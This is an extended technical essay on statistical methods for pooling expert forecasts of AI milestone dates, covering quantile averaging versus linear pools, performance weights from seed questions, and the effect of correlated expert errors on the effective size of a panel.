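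Many published timelines, including Müller and Bostrom's, are points on a median curve. The width of that curve mainly reflects how uncertain a typical respondent was. The width of a linear pool also reflects disagreement between respondents, so a reader who compares a median curve from one panel with a linear pool from another may wrongly conclude that one panel was much less sure than the other.

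Medians can also fail to add up to 100% if the organisers ask for the probability of each period instead of a cumulative probability. If three experts are each certain of a different decade, the median probability for every decade is zero. For this reason, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports averages for LEAP's scenario questions. Each panelist's probabilities add up to 100%, so the averages do too.

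### Whether to average probabilities or quantiles

The best-known case for averaging dates comes from Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They show that the two methods produce curves with the same mean, but that the quantile average always has the lower variance. In the example, both means are 28.3 years, while the standard deviation is 24.5 years for the linear pool and 15.1 for the quantile average. (This applies to averaging in years. Averaging in log time gives a mean of 22.7 years.)

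A narrower forecast is useful only if it is still calibrated. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the quantile average with the linear pool on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has collected expert judgments for decades, considers quantile averaging a serious mistake. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints produces an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and overlaps neither. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) proves more generally that the variance of a quantile average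 does not depend on how far apart the experts are. If the late expert's median moved to 400 years, the log-time average would move to 63 years, but its 90% date would still be only 3.6 times as far away as its 10% date.

Cooke then compared the rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers from their own fields. For each pooled forecast, he tested whether the true values fell between its quantiles about as often as they should. At the 5% level, the test rejected the quantile average in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only two, about as many as chance alone would produce. Failing in more than half of the studies is strong evidence against the quantile average, but the linear pool's passes are only weak evidence that it is well calibrated, because most studies had between 10 and 15 of these questions.

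The same test rejected nearly three quarters of the individual experts. The linear pool still passed because it widens when experts disagree, which makes up for individual intervals that are too narrow. Quantile averaging keeps the experts' typical width, so it also keeps their overconfidence.

The economic forecasters' results can be reconciled with Cooke's. People who forecast next year's inflation see the same published data, and their forecasts probably differ by less than each person's own uncertainty. A linear pool may then be needlessly wide. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng also note that a linear pool can be too dispersed, and they found that each method can be better in different parts of the distribution. AI researchers' opinions about milestones are much further apart, which makes their panels more like those in Cooke's studies.

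The pooling method also affects the central estimate. In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the linear pool was close to 200. Across all the studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically produced 1.46 times the error of the linear pool's median.

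Quantile averaging remains popular because organisers who have three dates from each expert can easily average them without fitting a curve. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts of the pandemic, adopted the method. AI milestones pose a further problem because an expert who sees a 20% chance of "never" has no 90% date to average. The linear pool avoids this problem because it only needs the expert's probabilities.

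### Making the pool more extreme

Some researchers recommend extremizing, which means pushing a pooled probability away from 50% (e.g. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*). A common formula raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

For example, two forecasters start at 50% on a yes-or-no event, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds and reach 84%. The average of the two forecasts is too low at 70%, because each forecast reflects only one of the pieces. Setting *a* to 2 corrects this exactly. But if both forecasters found the same piece, 70% is correct. The right power therefore depends on how much of the panel's evidence overlaps.

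Applying a power of 2 to the two-expert linear pool lowers the chance of reaching the milestone by year 10 from 25% to 10% and raises the chance by year 40 from 75% to 90%. The 80% interval shrinks from 6.6–61 years to about 10–40. Using a power of 2 assumes that the experts had entirely separate evidence, which is unlikely if they read the same papers, and even less likely after they have seen each other's arguments in a Delphi.

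Extremizing is also a problem for dates because it pushes probabilities away from 50%, which is not a natural starting point for arrival by a particular year. Suppose two researchers would have given a milestone a 5% chance within 10 years before seeing any evidence, and separate pieces of evidence raised both to 25%. Combining the evidence gives 68%, but extremizing would lower their shared 25% to 10%. A forecaster with hundreds of resolved questions can find out which power works best, but nobody has such a record for milestones decades away. Organisers of an AI panel therefore have good reason not to extremize the pooled curve.

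### The mean and the median in ESPAI

ESPAI's published dates come from the linear pool. In the AI Impacts reanalysis of the 2023 edition, Adamczewski tried each of the main alternatives and found that most would not work on the survey's data.

Averaging dates fails because a few respondents gave enormous numbers of years, which can push every date on the pooled curve out of reach.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers, which Adamczewski sees as a theoretical attraction. If one forecaster gives 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1%. But the method fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the pooled probability zero whatever the other forecasters answered. An answer of 100% likewise forces the result to 100%, and if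 both answers are present, the result is undefined.

Such answers are not rare. When ESPAI asked for the probability of FAOL within 10 years, the median response was 0%. Respondents' fitted curves also come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. Because computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1, they round some very high probabilities to 1 but keep equally extreme low ones above 0, which biases the result towards early dates.

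An analyst can avoid zeros by winsorizing, which means replacing every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself. The pooled probability then depends largely on the limit. In the two-expert example, the late expert's probability for year 10 is 0.28%. A lower limit of 0.1% leaves the geometric mean at 5%, a limit of 1% raises it to 9%, and a limit of 10% raises it to 25%, the same as the linear pool. Similarly, Adamczewski found that the linear pool of the ESPAI data roughly matched a geometric mean winsorized at 10% and 90%. He considers those limits too severe, since the survey asked for 10% and 90% dates, and he does not recommend winsorizing for headline results.

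That left him with the mean and the median of the probabilities. For every milestone he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median implies a narrower range of likely dates. In the early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which raises only the mean. Later, most respondents are nearly certain that the milestone will have been reached, and a doubtful minority holds the mean down.

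Adamczewski's preferred curve uses the median and combines the HLMI and FAOL answers. More people answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. The curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches 20% and 50% earlier, but reaches 80% later, in 2110. Adding the FAOL answers makes a pooled forecast later, so the earlier 80% date must be due almost entirely to using the median.

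He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it only because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or dates. The median can hide a split in the panel. In the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, respondents' probabilities form one cluster near zero and another near 100%. The median would jump from near zero to near 100% if the doubters went from a slight majority to a slight minority, whereas the mean would roughly reflect the share of respondents in each cluster. A planner who worries about early arrival has a stronger reason to prefer the mean, because the median can stay near zero even when almost half the panel gives a high probability.

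### Sampling error, disagreement and uncertainty

A published curve often has a shaded band around it. In earlier ESPAI reports, the band was a 95% bootstrap interval for the mean. To calculate one, the analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and pools their curves. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the pooled curves form the band. It shows how much the mean might have changed if, by chance, other people from the same population had responded.

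The bootstrap band around the pooled curve can be very narrow even when experts disagree widely. Suppose that half of 1,000 experts share the early expert's curve, which gives a 50% chance by year 10, and half share the late expert's, which gives less than 1%. The pooled chance is 25%, with a bootstrap interval of about 24% to 27%, but no expert on the panel gives a probability close to that range.

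In his own plot, Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, a quarter of the respondents gave less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. Shading the middle 95% would not have been useful, because it would have covered nearly the whole plot. Some of this spread comes from combining answers to differently worded questions, and he accepts that purists might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

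A pooled curve's width combines each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. For a linear pool, the variance separates them exactly:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

By the law of total variance, the variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. In the two-expert example, the experts' variances are 36 and 583 square years, which average 310. Their means are 11.3 and 45.3 years, which have a variance of 289. The total is 599, of which the experts' own uncertainty makes up 52% and their disagreement 48%. In log time, the two parts are 0.25 and 0.48, so disagreement makes up 66%. Because the shares depend on the time scale, a report that gives them should state which scale it uses.

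Murphy and colleagues explain in an appendix how the Forecasting Research Institute pools forecasts for LEAP. They fit a curve to each panelist's quartiles, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit and a gamma distribution for those with only one. They then combine the curves in a weighted linear pool and split its variance into panelists' own uncertainty and disagreement between them. Across all the questions that allowed panelists to express uncertainty, the experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement made up 51%. Among the general public, individual uncertainty made up only 37%.

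These questions were about quantities in given years, such as the percentage of ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030, so the shares of variance may not carry over to milestone dates. The shares also depend on the parts of the fitted curves below the 25% point and above the 75% point, which nobody asked the panelists about. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are less reliable there, and extreme values contribute heavily to a variance. If the experts are overconfident, their own uncertainty should make up more than half of the variance.

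Readers can easily confuse the different ranges, because the figures can be too similar to tell which range a report is quoting. For example, LEAP asked experts what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 8% to 54%, and the middle half of the experts' median forecasts runs from 10% to 50%. The typical expert's own quartiles were 10% and 43%.

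### Equal weights and weights by group

Organisers usually weight experts equally when they don't know who forecasts best. But this gives more weight to groups with more respondents, such as the AGI conference-goers in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers a quarter of the total weight each. Policy researchers were 34% of the experts and industry staff 20%, so on this adjustment alone an industry answer counts about 1.7 times as much as a policy answer. The weights also adjust for other characteristics, including age, sex and whether someone works at a leading AI company. Weighting by profession probably made little difference, because the four groups gave similar forecasts. It also doesn't favour the more accurate people within each group.

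### Weights from seed questions

Cooke's classical model sets weights by testing the experts. The organisers ask seed questions alongside the questions of interest. Seed questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question. The test gives two scores, whose product determines the expert's weight.

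The first score, for calibration, starts from where the true answers should fall. Over many questions, 5% of them should be below an expert's lowest quantile, 45% between the lowest and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above that. If *s*ᵢ is the share actually found in each of the four ranges and *p*ᵢ the expected share, the mismatch is

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

For *N* seed questions, 2*NI* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. The score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. The mismatch *I* is then 0.044 and the score is 0.83. A second expert, with narrower intervals, has counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, so *I* is 0.31 and the score is 0.10.

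The second score, for informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background. It prevents someone from earning a high weight by giving intervals so wide that they always contain the true value. If the first expert scores 1.0 for informativeness and the second 1.7, multiplying by their calibration scores gives 0.83 and 0.17. These products sum to 1, so they are also the weights, and the second expert's narrower intervals do not make up for poor calibration. The organisers can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight.

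In the running example, the linear pool's probability of reaching the milestone by year 10 would rise from 25% to 42% if the first expert had the 10-year median, and fall to 9% if that expert had the 40-year median. Weights can therefore matter as much as the pooling rule.

Weights that fit the seed questions must also work on other questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by setting the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scoring the pool on the rest. In a study with ten seed questions, for example, they repeated the test for all 45 ways of holding out two. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur by chance less than once in five million times. The performance-weighted pools were slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared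 with 0.54, but were much more informative.

Experts differ in performance by more than chance would explain. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the differences in performance were much smaller than in the real panels.

This is good evidence that testing experts can improve a pool, but the score that improved is built from the same two measures that set the weights. The gain was also largest when a single expert received all the weight, so the result depends on one person's knowledge. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared many aggregation methods and found that most performed similarly, but that most also beat the plain average and the median. This gives some independent support for moving beyond simple formulas.

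For an AI panel, the harder problem is finding suitable seed questions. Organisers could ask for forecasts of benchmark scores or data-centre spending six months ahead. Someone who follows the industry closely would do well on these, but might know no more than anyone else about whether present methods can automate every job by 2050. Cooke's seed questions also differed from the questions that mattered, though usually by less. Performance weights are easier to defend for milestones a few years away, and organisers who use them for later ones should also publish the equally weighted curve.

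### Weights from judgment

Without seed questions, people can still weight forecasts by how much they trust them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, did this in a review of ten forecasts of transformative or general AI, including the 2022 ESPAI. Eight staff members privately weighted the forecasts, five of which came from explicit models and five from people's judgment. The forecasts are now several years old, but the review shows how such weights behave.

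The staff agreed that two of the models deserved most of the weight but not how to divide it. Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates the computing power needed for general intelligence from biological comparisons, received weights from 0.14 to 0.83. It gives a 47% chance by 2050, while the next most trusted model gives 11%. In a linear pool of the five models, the chance by 2050 is about 41% with the weights of the member who trusted Cotra's model most and 16% with those of the member who trusted it least, a difference that the average weights don't show.

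Epoch AI pooled the models linearly, because they start from rival assumptions and a weight can represent the probability that a model's assumptions are right. It pooled the judgments using the geometric mean of odds, on the grounds that each forecaster had already taken everything into account. The pooled medians were 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. The review warns that the models' pooled result depends even more on the pooling rule than on the weights. That seems to apply mainly to very distant dates, since on the review's published figures, switching to the geometric mean of odds would lower the models' probability for 2050 by only about five percentage points.

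Judgmental weights can reflect information that no test captures, such as a flaw in a model's assumptions. But the people who set them can see each forecast and may favour those that match their own expectations. In the review, staff who gave more weight to Cotra's model also tended to give more to her personal forecast, which relied on the same model. Organisers can reduce this risk by setting the weights before anyone sees the dates.

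## Treating forecasts as evidence when experts share errors

Treating Cotra's model and her personal forecast as independent evidence counts some of the evidence twice. The same double counting happens on a larger scale when forty panelists have read the same papers, and averaging their distributions doesn't reveal it. To estimate how much evidence a panel's forecasts provide together, an analyst can treat each forecast as an imperfect measurement of the milestone's date and estimate how correlated their errors are.

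### Forecasts as data

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, traces this approach to Morris, who developed it in the early 1970s. It starts with a decision maker, such as an official who has to plan for the milestone. The official has a prior for the date, hears the experts, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(date | forecasts) ∝ P(date) × P(forecasts | date).

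The last term is the likelihood, the probability that the experts would give these forecasts if the milestone were going to arrive on that date. To estimate it, the official needs an opinion about the experts as well as about AI. For example, if AI researchers habitually give dates that are too early, a forecast of 20 years is more likely when the true wait is 30 years than when it is 15.

Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance that the milestone will arrive within 20 years. The official thinks such forecasts are as likely to be too long as too short, and that their errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm of the waiting time. The official has no other information and uses a flat prior in log years, which gives the period from 5 to 10 years the same weight as the period from 10 to 20. The official's 90% interval for the milestone then runs from 5 to 75 years.

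When a second expert answers, the official needs the probability of both forecasts together. The official can multiply the two likelihoods if the experts' errors are independent, but otherwise needs a joint distribution of the errors. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) provides a model with such a distribution. The model is reasonably easy to work with if the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

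Kahn applies the same idea to yes-or-no questions. He measures each expert's evidence by how far it moves the log odds from a shared starting probability. If *n* experts are equally accurate and well calibrated, and their forecasts have correlation *ρ* given the outcome, the official should multiply their average movement by *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

This determines how far to push the pooled probability, which extremizing leaves open. In the earlier example, two researchers started at 5% for a milestone within 10 years and both moved to 25%. If their evidence is entirely separate, the multiplier is 2 and the combined probability is 68%. If *ρ* is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.33 and the probability is 38%. If *ρ* is 1, the second researcher adds no new evidence, and the probability stays at 25%.

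### The effective number of experts

The same expression gives the value of a panel that forecasts a date. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate, with an error variance of *σ*², and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*. The variance of the sum of their errors is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are *n* variances of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

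variance = *σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*.

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would carry as much information as the actual panel:

*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

For example, twenty experts give 50% dates with a geometric mean of 20 years from now, and each expert's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 in log time. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.8/√20, or 0.18, and the official's 90% interval is about 15 to 27 years. If the correlation *ρ* between their errors is 0.4, the twenty forecasts are as informative as those of about 2.3 independent experts. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.52, and the interval is about 8 to 47 years.

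Inviting more people of the same kind would barely help. For positive *ρ*, the variance of the average can also be written as *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n*. The first term comes from errors that everyone shares, so it stays the same however many people answer. The second comes from individual errors, which cancel as the panel grows. The effective number of experts therefore cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2.5 here. Even a panel of a million would have an interval of about 9 to 46 years.

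*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that when experts' errors are correlated, the limits on how much their forecasts can tell us "tend to be remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) calls this result surprising in its full title. If the errors of the 1,714 researchers who answered ESPAI's HLMI question in 2023 had a correlation of only 0.1, their combined forecasts would be worth less than those of ten independent experts.

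Kahn used simulated forecasts to test how ignoring correlation affects accuracy. In each of three sets, ten equally skilled experts forecast 500 yes-or-no events, with *ρ* at 0, 0.2 or 0.5. A formula that assumed independence did as well as Kahn's own when *ρ* was 0, but its scores fell steeply as *ρ* and the number of experts rose. A plain average of the probabilities did much worse than Kahn's formula at low correlations and matched it when *ρ* was 0.5. This helps explain why averages are hard to beat in practice. Averaging loses information when experts are independent, but it does not make the combined forecast more confident when more experts repeat the same thing.

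### What one outsider adds

The formula also shows whom to invite next. Suppose a panel has ten experts from one school of thought, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of their average is 0.64 times that of a single expert. Ten more from the same school would lower it to 0.62. One equally accurate outsider whose errors are independent of the school's would lower it to 0.39 if given the best weight, 39% of the total. If all eleven were weighted equally, the variance would be 0.54, still lower than with twenty experts from the school.

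With the best weights, an independent outsider whose typical error was more than four times that of a member of the school would still improve the pooled forecast as much as the ten extra members. The outsider's weight would be only about 3%.

Complete independence is unrealistic, since an economist and a computer scientist can both fail to foresee the same war. If the equally accurate outsider's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of each member of the school, the variance falls to 0.53, rather than the 0.39 expected with independent errors. Adding the outsider still reduces the variance much more than adding ten more members of the school would, which supports the small, varied panels that Delphi organisers try to recruit.

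### Negative weights

When some pairs of experts are more alike than others, the best weights are unequal, and some can be negative. A negative weight can be correct when experts have read each other's forecasts, even though it means that a later date from one expert makes the combined date earlier. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models this situation as a network in which each expert sees some colleagues' forecasts before reporting.

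Suppose three experts have equally good, independent information and would separately forecast 10, 40 and 40 years until an AI milestone. The first expert publishes her forecast. The other two read it, average it with their own, and each report 25 years. The average of the three reports is 20 years, but the average of the three original forecasts is 30. Recovering the 30 requires a weight of ⅔ for each of the two readers and −⅓ for the first expert, because her forecast already makes up half of each of theirs.

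The adjusted weights help only if the official is right about which experts read the published forecast. If the other two experts never saw it and reached 25 years on their own, the correct answer is the plain average, 20 years, but the adjusted weights still give 30. The weighted forecast is then no more accurate on average than a single expert, and its error variance is three times that of the plain average.

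Differences in accuracy can also produce negative weights. With two experts, the less accurate one's weight turns negative when *ρ* exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the threshold is 0.625. An analyst who estimates *ρ* at 0.55 will move the combined date from the more accurate expert's date towards the less accurate expert's, while one who estimates it at 0.7 will move it in the opposite direction. Few panels have the data to tell 0.55 from 0.7. Kahn also notes that estimated weights are sensitive when forecasts nearly duplicate each other. Keeping every weight at or above zero is safer unless the organiser knows exactly how one forecast fed into another.

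### Where shared errors come from

AI researchers would share some errors even if they had never met. Nobody can know today whether a war will cut the supply of chips in 2031, or whether someone will discover a much better training method in 2034. If such events account for 30% of the variance of a typical expert's error and affect everyone's error in the same way, *ρ* is at least 0.3 before considering what the experts have read. More of these events can happen over decades than in a year, so *ρ* is probably higher for forecasts decades ahead than for forecasts of next year's test scores.

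Experts' errors are also more correlated when they rely on the same information. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who all use the same dataset. Averaging their advice removes any slight differences in how they may interpret the data, but even a thousand consultants can't provide more information than the dataset contains.

AI researchers have several such datasets in common. They see the same benchmark results, and Sarma and colleagues note that questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into models' training data, so anyone who judged progress by those scores would have been too optimistic. They also rely on the same few models of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues say that Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's model of how AI could speed up AI research shape expectations across research, industry and government, although nobody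 has systematically and independently replicated either one.

Published survey results also feed back into later surveys. A researcher with no strong opinion may look up ESPAI's result before answering the next survey, so the earlier respondents' views are counted again through her answer. Colleagues at the same company hear the same internal forecasts, and panelists may have asked the same language model. Delphi feedback can also raise *ρ* by giving everyone the same summary.

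People with first-hand experience can still share an error. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A survey of those developers would have found mistaken agreement that the tools sped them up.

Evidence that experts share can also change the best central estimate. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) recommend combining people's evidence instead of their probabilities, and counting shared observations only once. For example, one person has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and another has seen 3 in 10, so both estimate the chance of heads at 30%. If they watched different tosses, they have 110 tosses of evidence between them. If the second person's ten tosses were among the first person's hundred,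 the second person adds no evidence and the total stays at 100.

In that example the combined estimate is 30% either way, but in another of their cases it falls outside the range of the individual answers. Suppose two researchers each know of ten attempts to automate a kind of job. Both have read about the same five successes, and each has seen five unpublished failures that the other hasn't. With no other information, each would give the next attempt a 50% chance. Together they know of 15 attempts with five successes, so the combined estimate is 33%. If a field publishes only its successes, a panel's average will be too optimistic even when every member has reasoned correctly from what they know.

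Nobody can count the evidence behind a milestone date this neatly. Babic and colleagues accept that when the evidence is unknown, their method offers only a benchmark for judging whether a combination is reasonable, not a procedure for producing one. But organisers of a Delphi can compile a rough list of the evidence from the panelists' written reasons. If fifteen of twenty panelists cite the same chart, the organisers know that an error in that chart would do the most damage, and can look for panelists who rely on something else.

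### Agreement between methods

Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They argue that this consistent shift across independent methods "strengthens the signal", although all the methods have serious limitations. The strength of that signal depends on how independent the methods are.

Suppose that each method has an 80% chance of moving to an earlier date if AGI is closer than people thought, and a 40% chance if it is not. A move by one method then doubles the odds that AGI is closer. If three methods move for separate reasons, the odds rise eightfold, and an official who started at 50% ends at 89%. If all three move because of the same event, the odds only double, and the official ends at 67%.

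The report's account of the methods suggests a figure nearer the lower one. Forecasts on the platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and prediction markets often changed quickly after major model releases. The computing models' forecasts changed when analysts added newer data on computing power and algorithms. Researchers who answer surveys follow the same releases and trends. Sarma and colleagues also mention corporate investment as an indirect forecast. But they warn that the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims about timing, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other instead of providing independent confirmation.

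Still, the agreement is good evidence that the shift did not come from a fault in one method, because each method has weaknesses that the others lack. For example, survey wording cannot explain a change in a computing model, and thin trading on a market cannot explain a change in a survey. The agreement is much weaker evidence on whether rapid progress on benchmarks means that machines will soon be able to do whole jobs, since all the methods depend on that link in some way. An official could test the claim by asking what each method would have forecast without the information it shares with the others.

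### Why disagreement does not rule out a common error

The same report finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This shows that training and data do not determine the answer, but it does not rule out a high *ρ*, because experts can disagree widely and still all be wrong in the same direction.

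An expert's error has a common part, with variance *ρσ*², and an individual part, with variance (1 − *ρ*)*σ*². Disagreement comes only from the individual part. In the example of twenty experts with *ρ* at 0.4, their 50% dates have a standard deviation of about 0.62 in log time, so roughly two thirds of the dates fall between 11 and 37 years. About a third of the time, the common error will shift all their dates by a factor of more than 1.6, even though this much disagreement can make the experts look independent.

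If an unnoticed flaw in a popular benchmark had halved every answer, the ratios between the answers would be unchanged, so no one could detect the error from the answers alone. A bootstrap interval would not account for this error either. For these twenty experts, the bootstrap interval would be about 16 to 25 years, even narrower than the interval that assumes independence.

RAND's 1964 automation panel may have had such an error, since most of its even-odds dates passed without the machine it expected. But one milestone cannot establish how large the error was, because even a good forecaster sometimes gives even odds to a date that passes without the event. To measure *ρ*, an organiser needs many questions with known answers.

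### Estimating the correlation

Seed questions, which Cooke uses to weight experts, can also show how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. This requires comparing their errors rather than their forecasts, since two accurate forecasters will give similar answers simply because both are close to the truth.

A simple estimate needs only two figures. Let *S* be the average squared error of the individual experts and *V* the average squared error of the panel's mean forecast, both across all the questions. Rearranging the variance formula gives

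*ρ* = (*nV*/*S* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

If ten experts have *S* = 0.64 and *V* = 0.26, *ρ* is 0.34. With independent errors, *V* would have been only 0.064.

This estimate is rough when there are few questions. If the errors are normal, the questions are unrelated and *S* is exact, ten questions give a 90% interval for *ρ* of 0.14 to 1. A hundred questions narrow it to between 0.25 and 0.47. Most of the studies in Cooke's comparison of pooling rules had 10 to 15 questions. AI questions are also usually related, because an unexpectedly good model can change the answers to fifty of them at once.

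The best evidence on how common dependence is comes from Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*. He checked every study in Cooke's database at Delft University of Technology for two kinds of correlation. In within-expert correlation, one person's errors on different questions are related. In between-expert correlation, which *ρ* measures, different people's errors on the same question are related. Between-expert correlation was more common, and in the studies where it appeared, models that included it produced better forecasts than models without it.

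That is a good reason to doubt the assumption of independence in most mathematical pooling methods. It does not supply a value of *ρ* for AI timelines, because the experts in these studies answered questions that analysts could check, and experts' errors about the distant future may be more alike.

A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) used 85 people's answers to 180 questions. Its model gives each person a level of skill and each question a level of difficulty, so it can represent questions that most people get wrong. It had better Brier scores (the squared gap between probabilities and outcomes) than related Bayesian models, and the models that assumed independence were overconfident.

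A model with more free parameters needs more data. A panel of twenty has 190 pairs of experts, each with its own possible correlation. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of resolved questions needed to find a nearly optimal formula can grow exponentially with the size of the panel if experts' information may be related in any way. If their information is independent once the outcome is known, the number needed does not depend on panel size. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* suggests that simple methods hold up well with few data because estimating skill and correlation introduces errors of its own. For most AI panels, the data can support at most one *ρ* for all pairs, or one within groups and another between them.

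### Groups and copulas

A hierarchical model places experts in groups, with an error common to each group and individual errors that vary around it. Suppose a panel has eight people from AI companies and two economists. Suppose also that 60% of each person's error variance is common to their group, and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. The error variance of the company group's average is then 0.65 times that of one expert, and that of the economists' average is 0.80 times. The weights that minimize the pooled forecast's error variance are 55% for the company group and 45% for the economists, compared with 80% and 20% if every expert had equal weight. LEAP's practice of giving four professions a quarter of the weight each has a similar effect, though for a different reason.

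Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, use a clustering algorithm to group experts who gave similar answers to the seed questions. They considered asking experts what knowledge they had in common, but thought the experts might not know. The model then fits a curve to each expert's quantiles, shifts and widens it to correct for that expert's past errors, combines the curves within each group, and combines the groups into one distribution.

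On studies from the Delft database, this model gave similar medians to Cooke's performance weights but wider ranges, which were better calibrated and less informative. The model also corrected each expert's overconfidence, so some of the extra width may have come from that correction rather than from the treatment of dependence. Merrick, van Dorp and Singh, who studied ferry safety in Washington State, similarly used a Bayesian model that can estimate dependence from the experts' responses. Responses can show which experts think alike, but clustering cannot detect an error that every group makes. Detecting such an error requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

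The examples so far assume that errors in log time follow a normal distribution. A copula removes that assumption. It is a function that describes how several quantities depend on each other, separately from the shape of each one's own distribution, so every expert can keep the Weibull or other curve that fits their answers. With a flat prior, the official's density for the date is

*f*(*t*) ∝ *c*(*F*₁(*t*), …, *F*ₙ(*t*)) × *f*₁(*t*) × … × *f*ₙ(*t*),

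where *F*₁ is the first expert's cumulative curve, *f*₁ is its density, and *c* is the density of the copula. If the errors are independent, *c* equals 1 and the experts' densities are simply multiplied together. If all twenty experts give lognormal curves with a standard deviation of 0.8, a normal copula with *ρ* at 0.4 reproduces the interval of 8 to 47 years.

The choice of copula matters most for dates that would surprise everyone. A normal copula treats very large errors as nearly independent, even when ordinary errors are closely related. Other copulas make it more likely that experts are badly wrong together, which seems more realistic for a milestone that might need an unknown breakthrough. But an organiser with too few resolved questions to estimate *ρ* also cannot estimate how extreme errors are related, so for now the choice is a matter of judgment.

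### Reporting a range when the correlation is unknown

With no resolved forecasts from which to estimate *ρ*, the organisers of an AI panel can calculate the result for several values and publish all of them. For the twenty experts whose dates average 20 years:

| *ρ* | Effective number of experts | 90% interval | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 to 27 years | less than 0.01% |
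| 0.2 | 4.2 | 10 to 38 years | 4% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 8 to 47 years | 9% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 7 to 56 years | 14% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 6 to 65 years | 17% |

Raising the assumed correlation from 0 to 0.2 changes the result most. An official who assumes independence can ignore the next decade altogether, but one who allows for even a modest correlation has to plan for it. The choice matters less above 0.4, so the organisers can give useful advice without a precise value. Events that nobody can foresee are enough reason to leave out the top row, which assumes independence.

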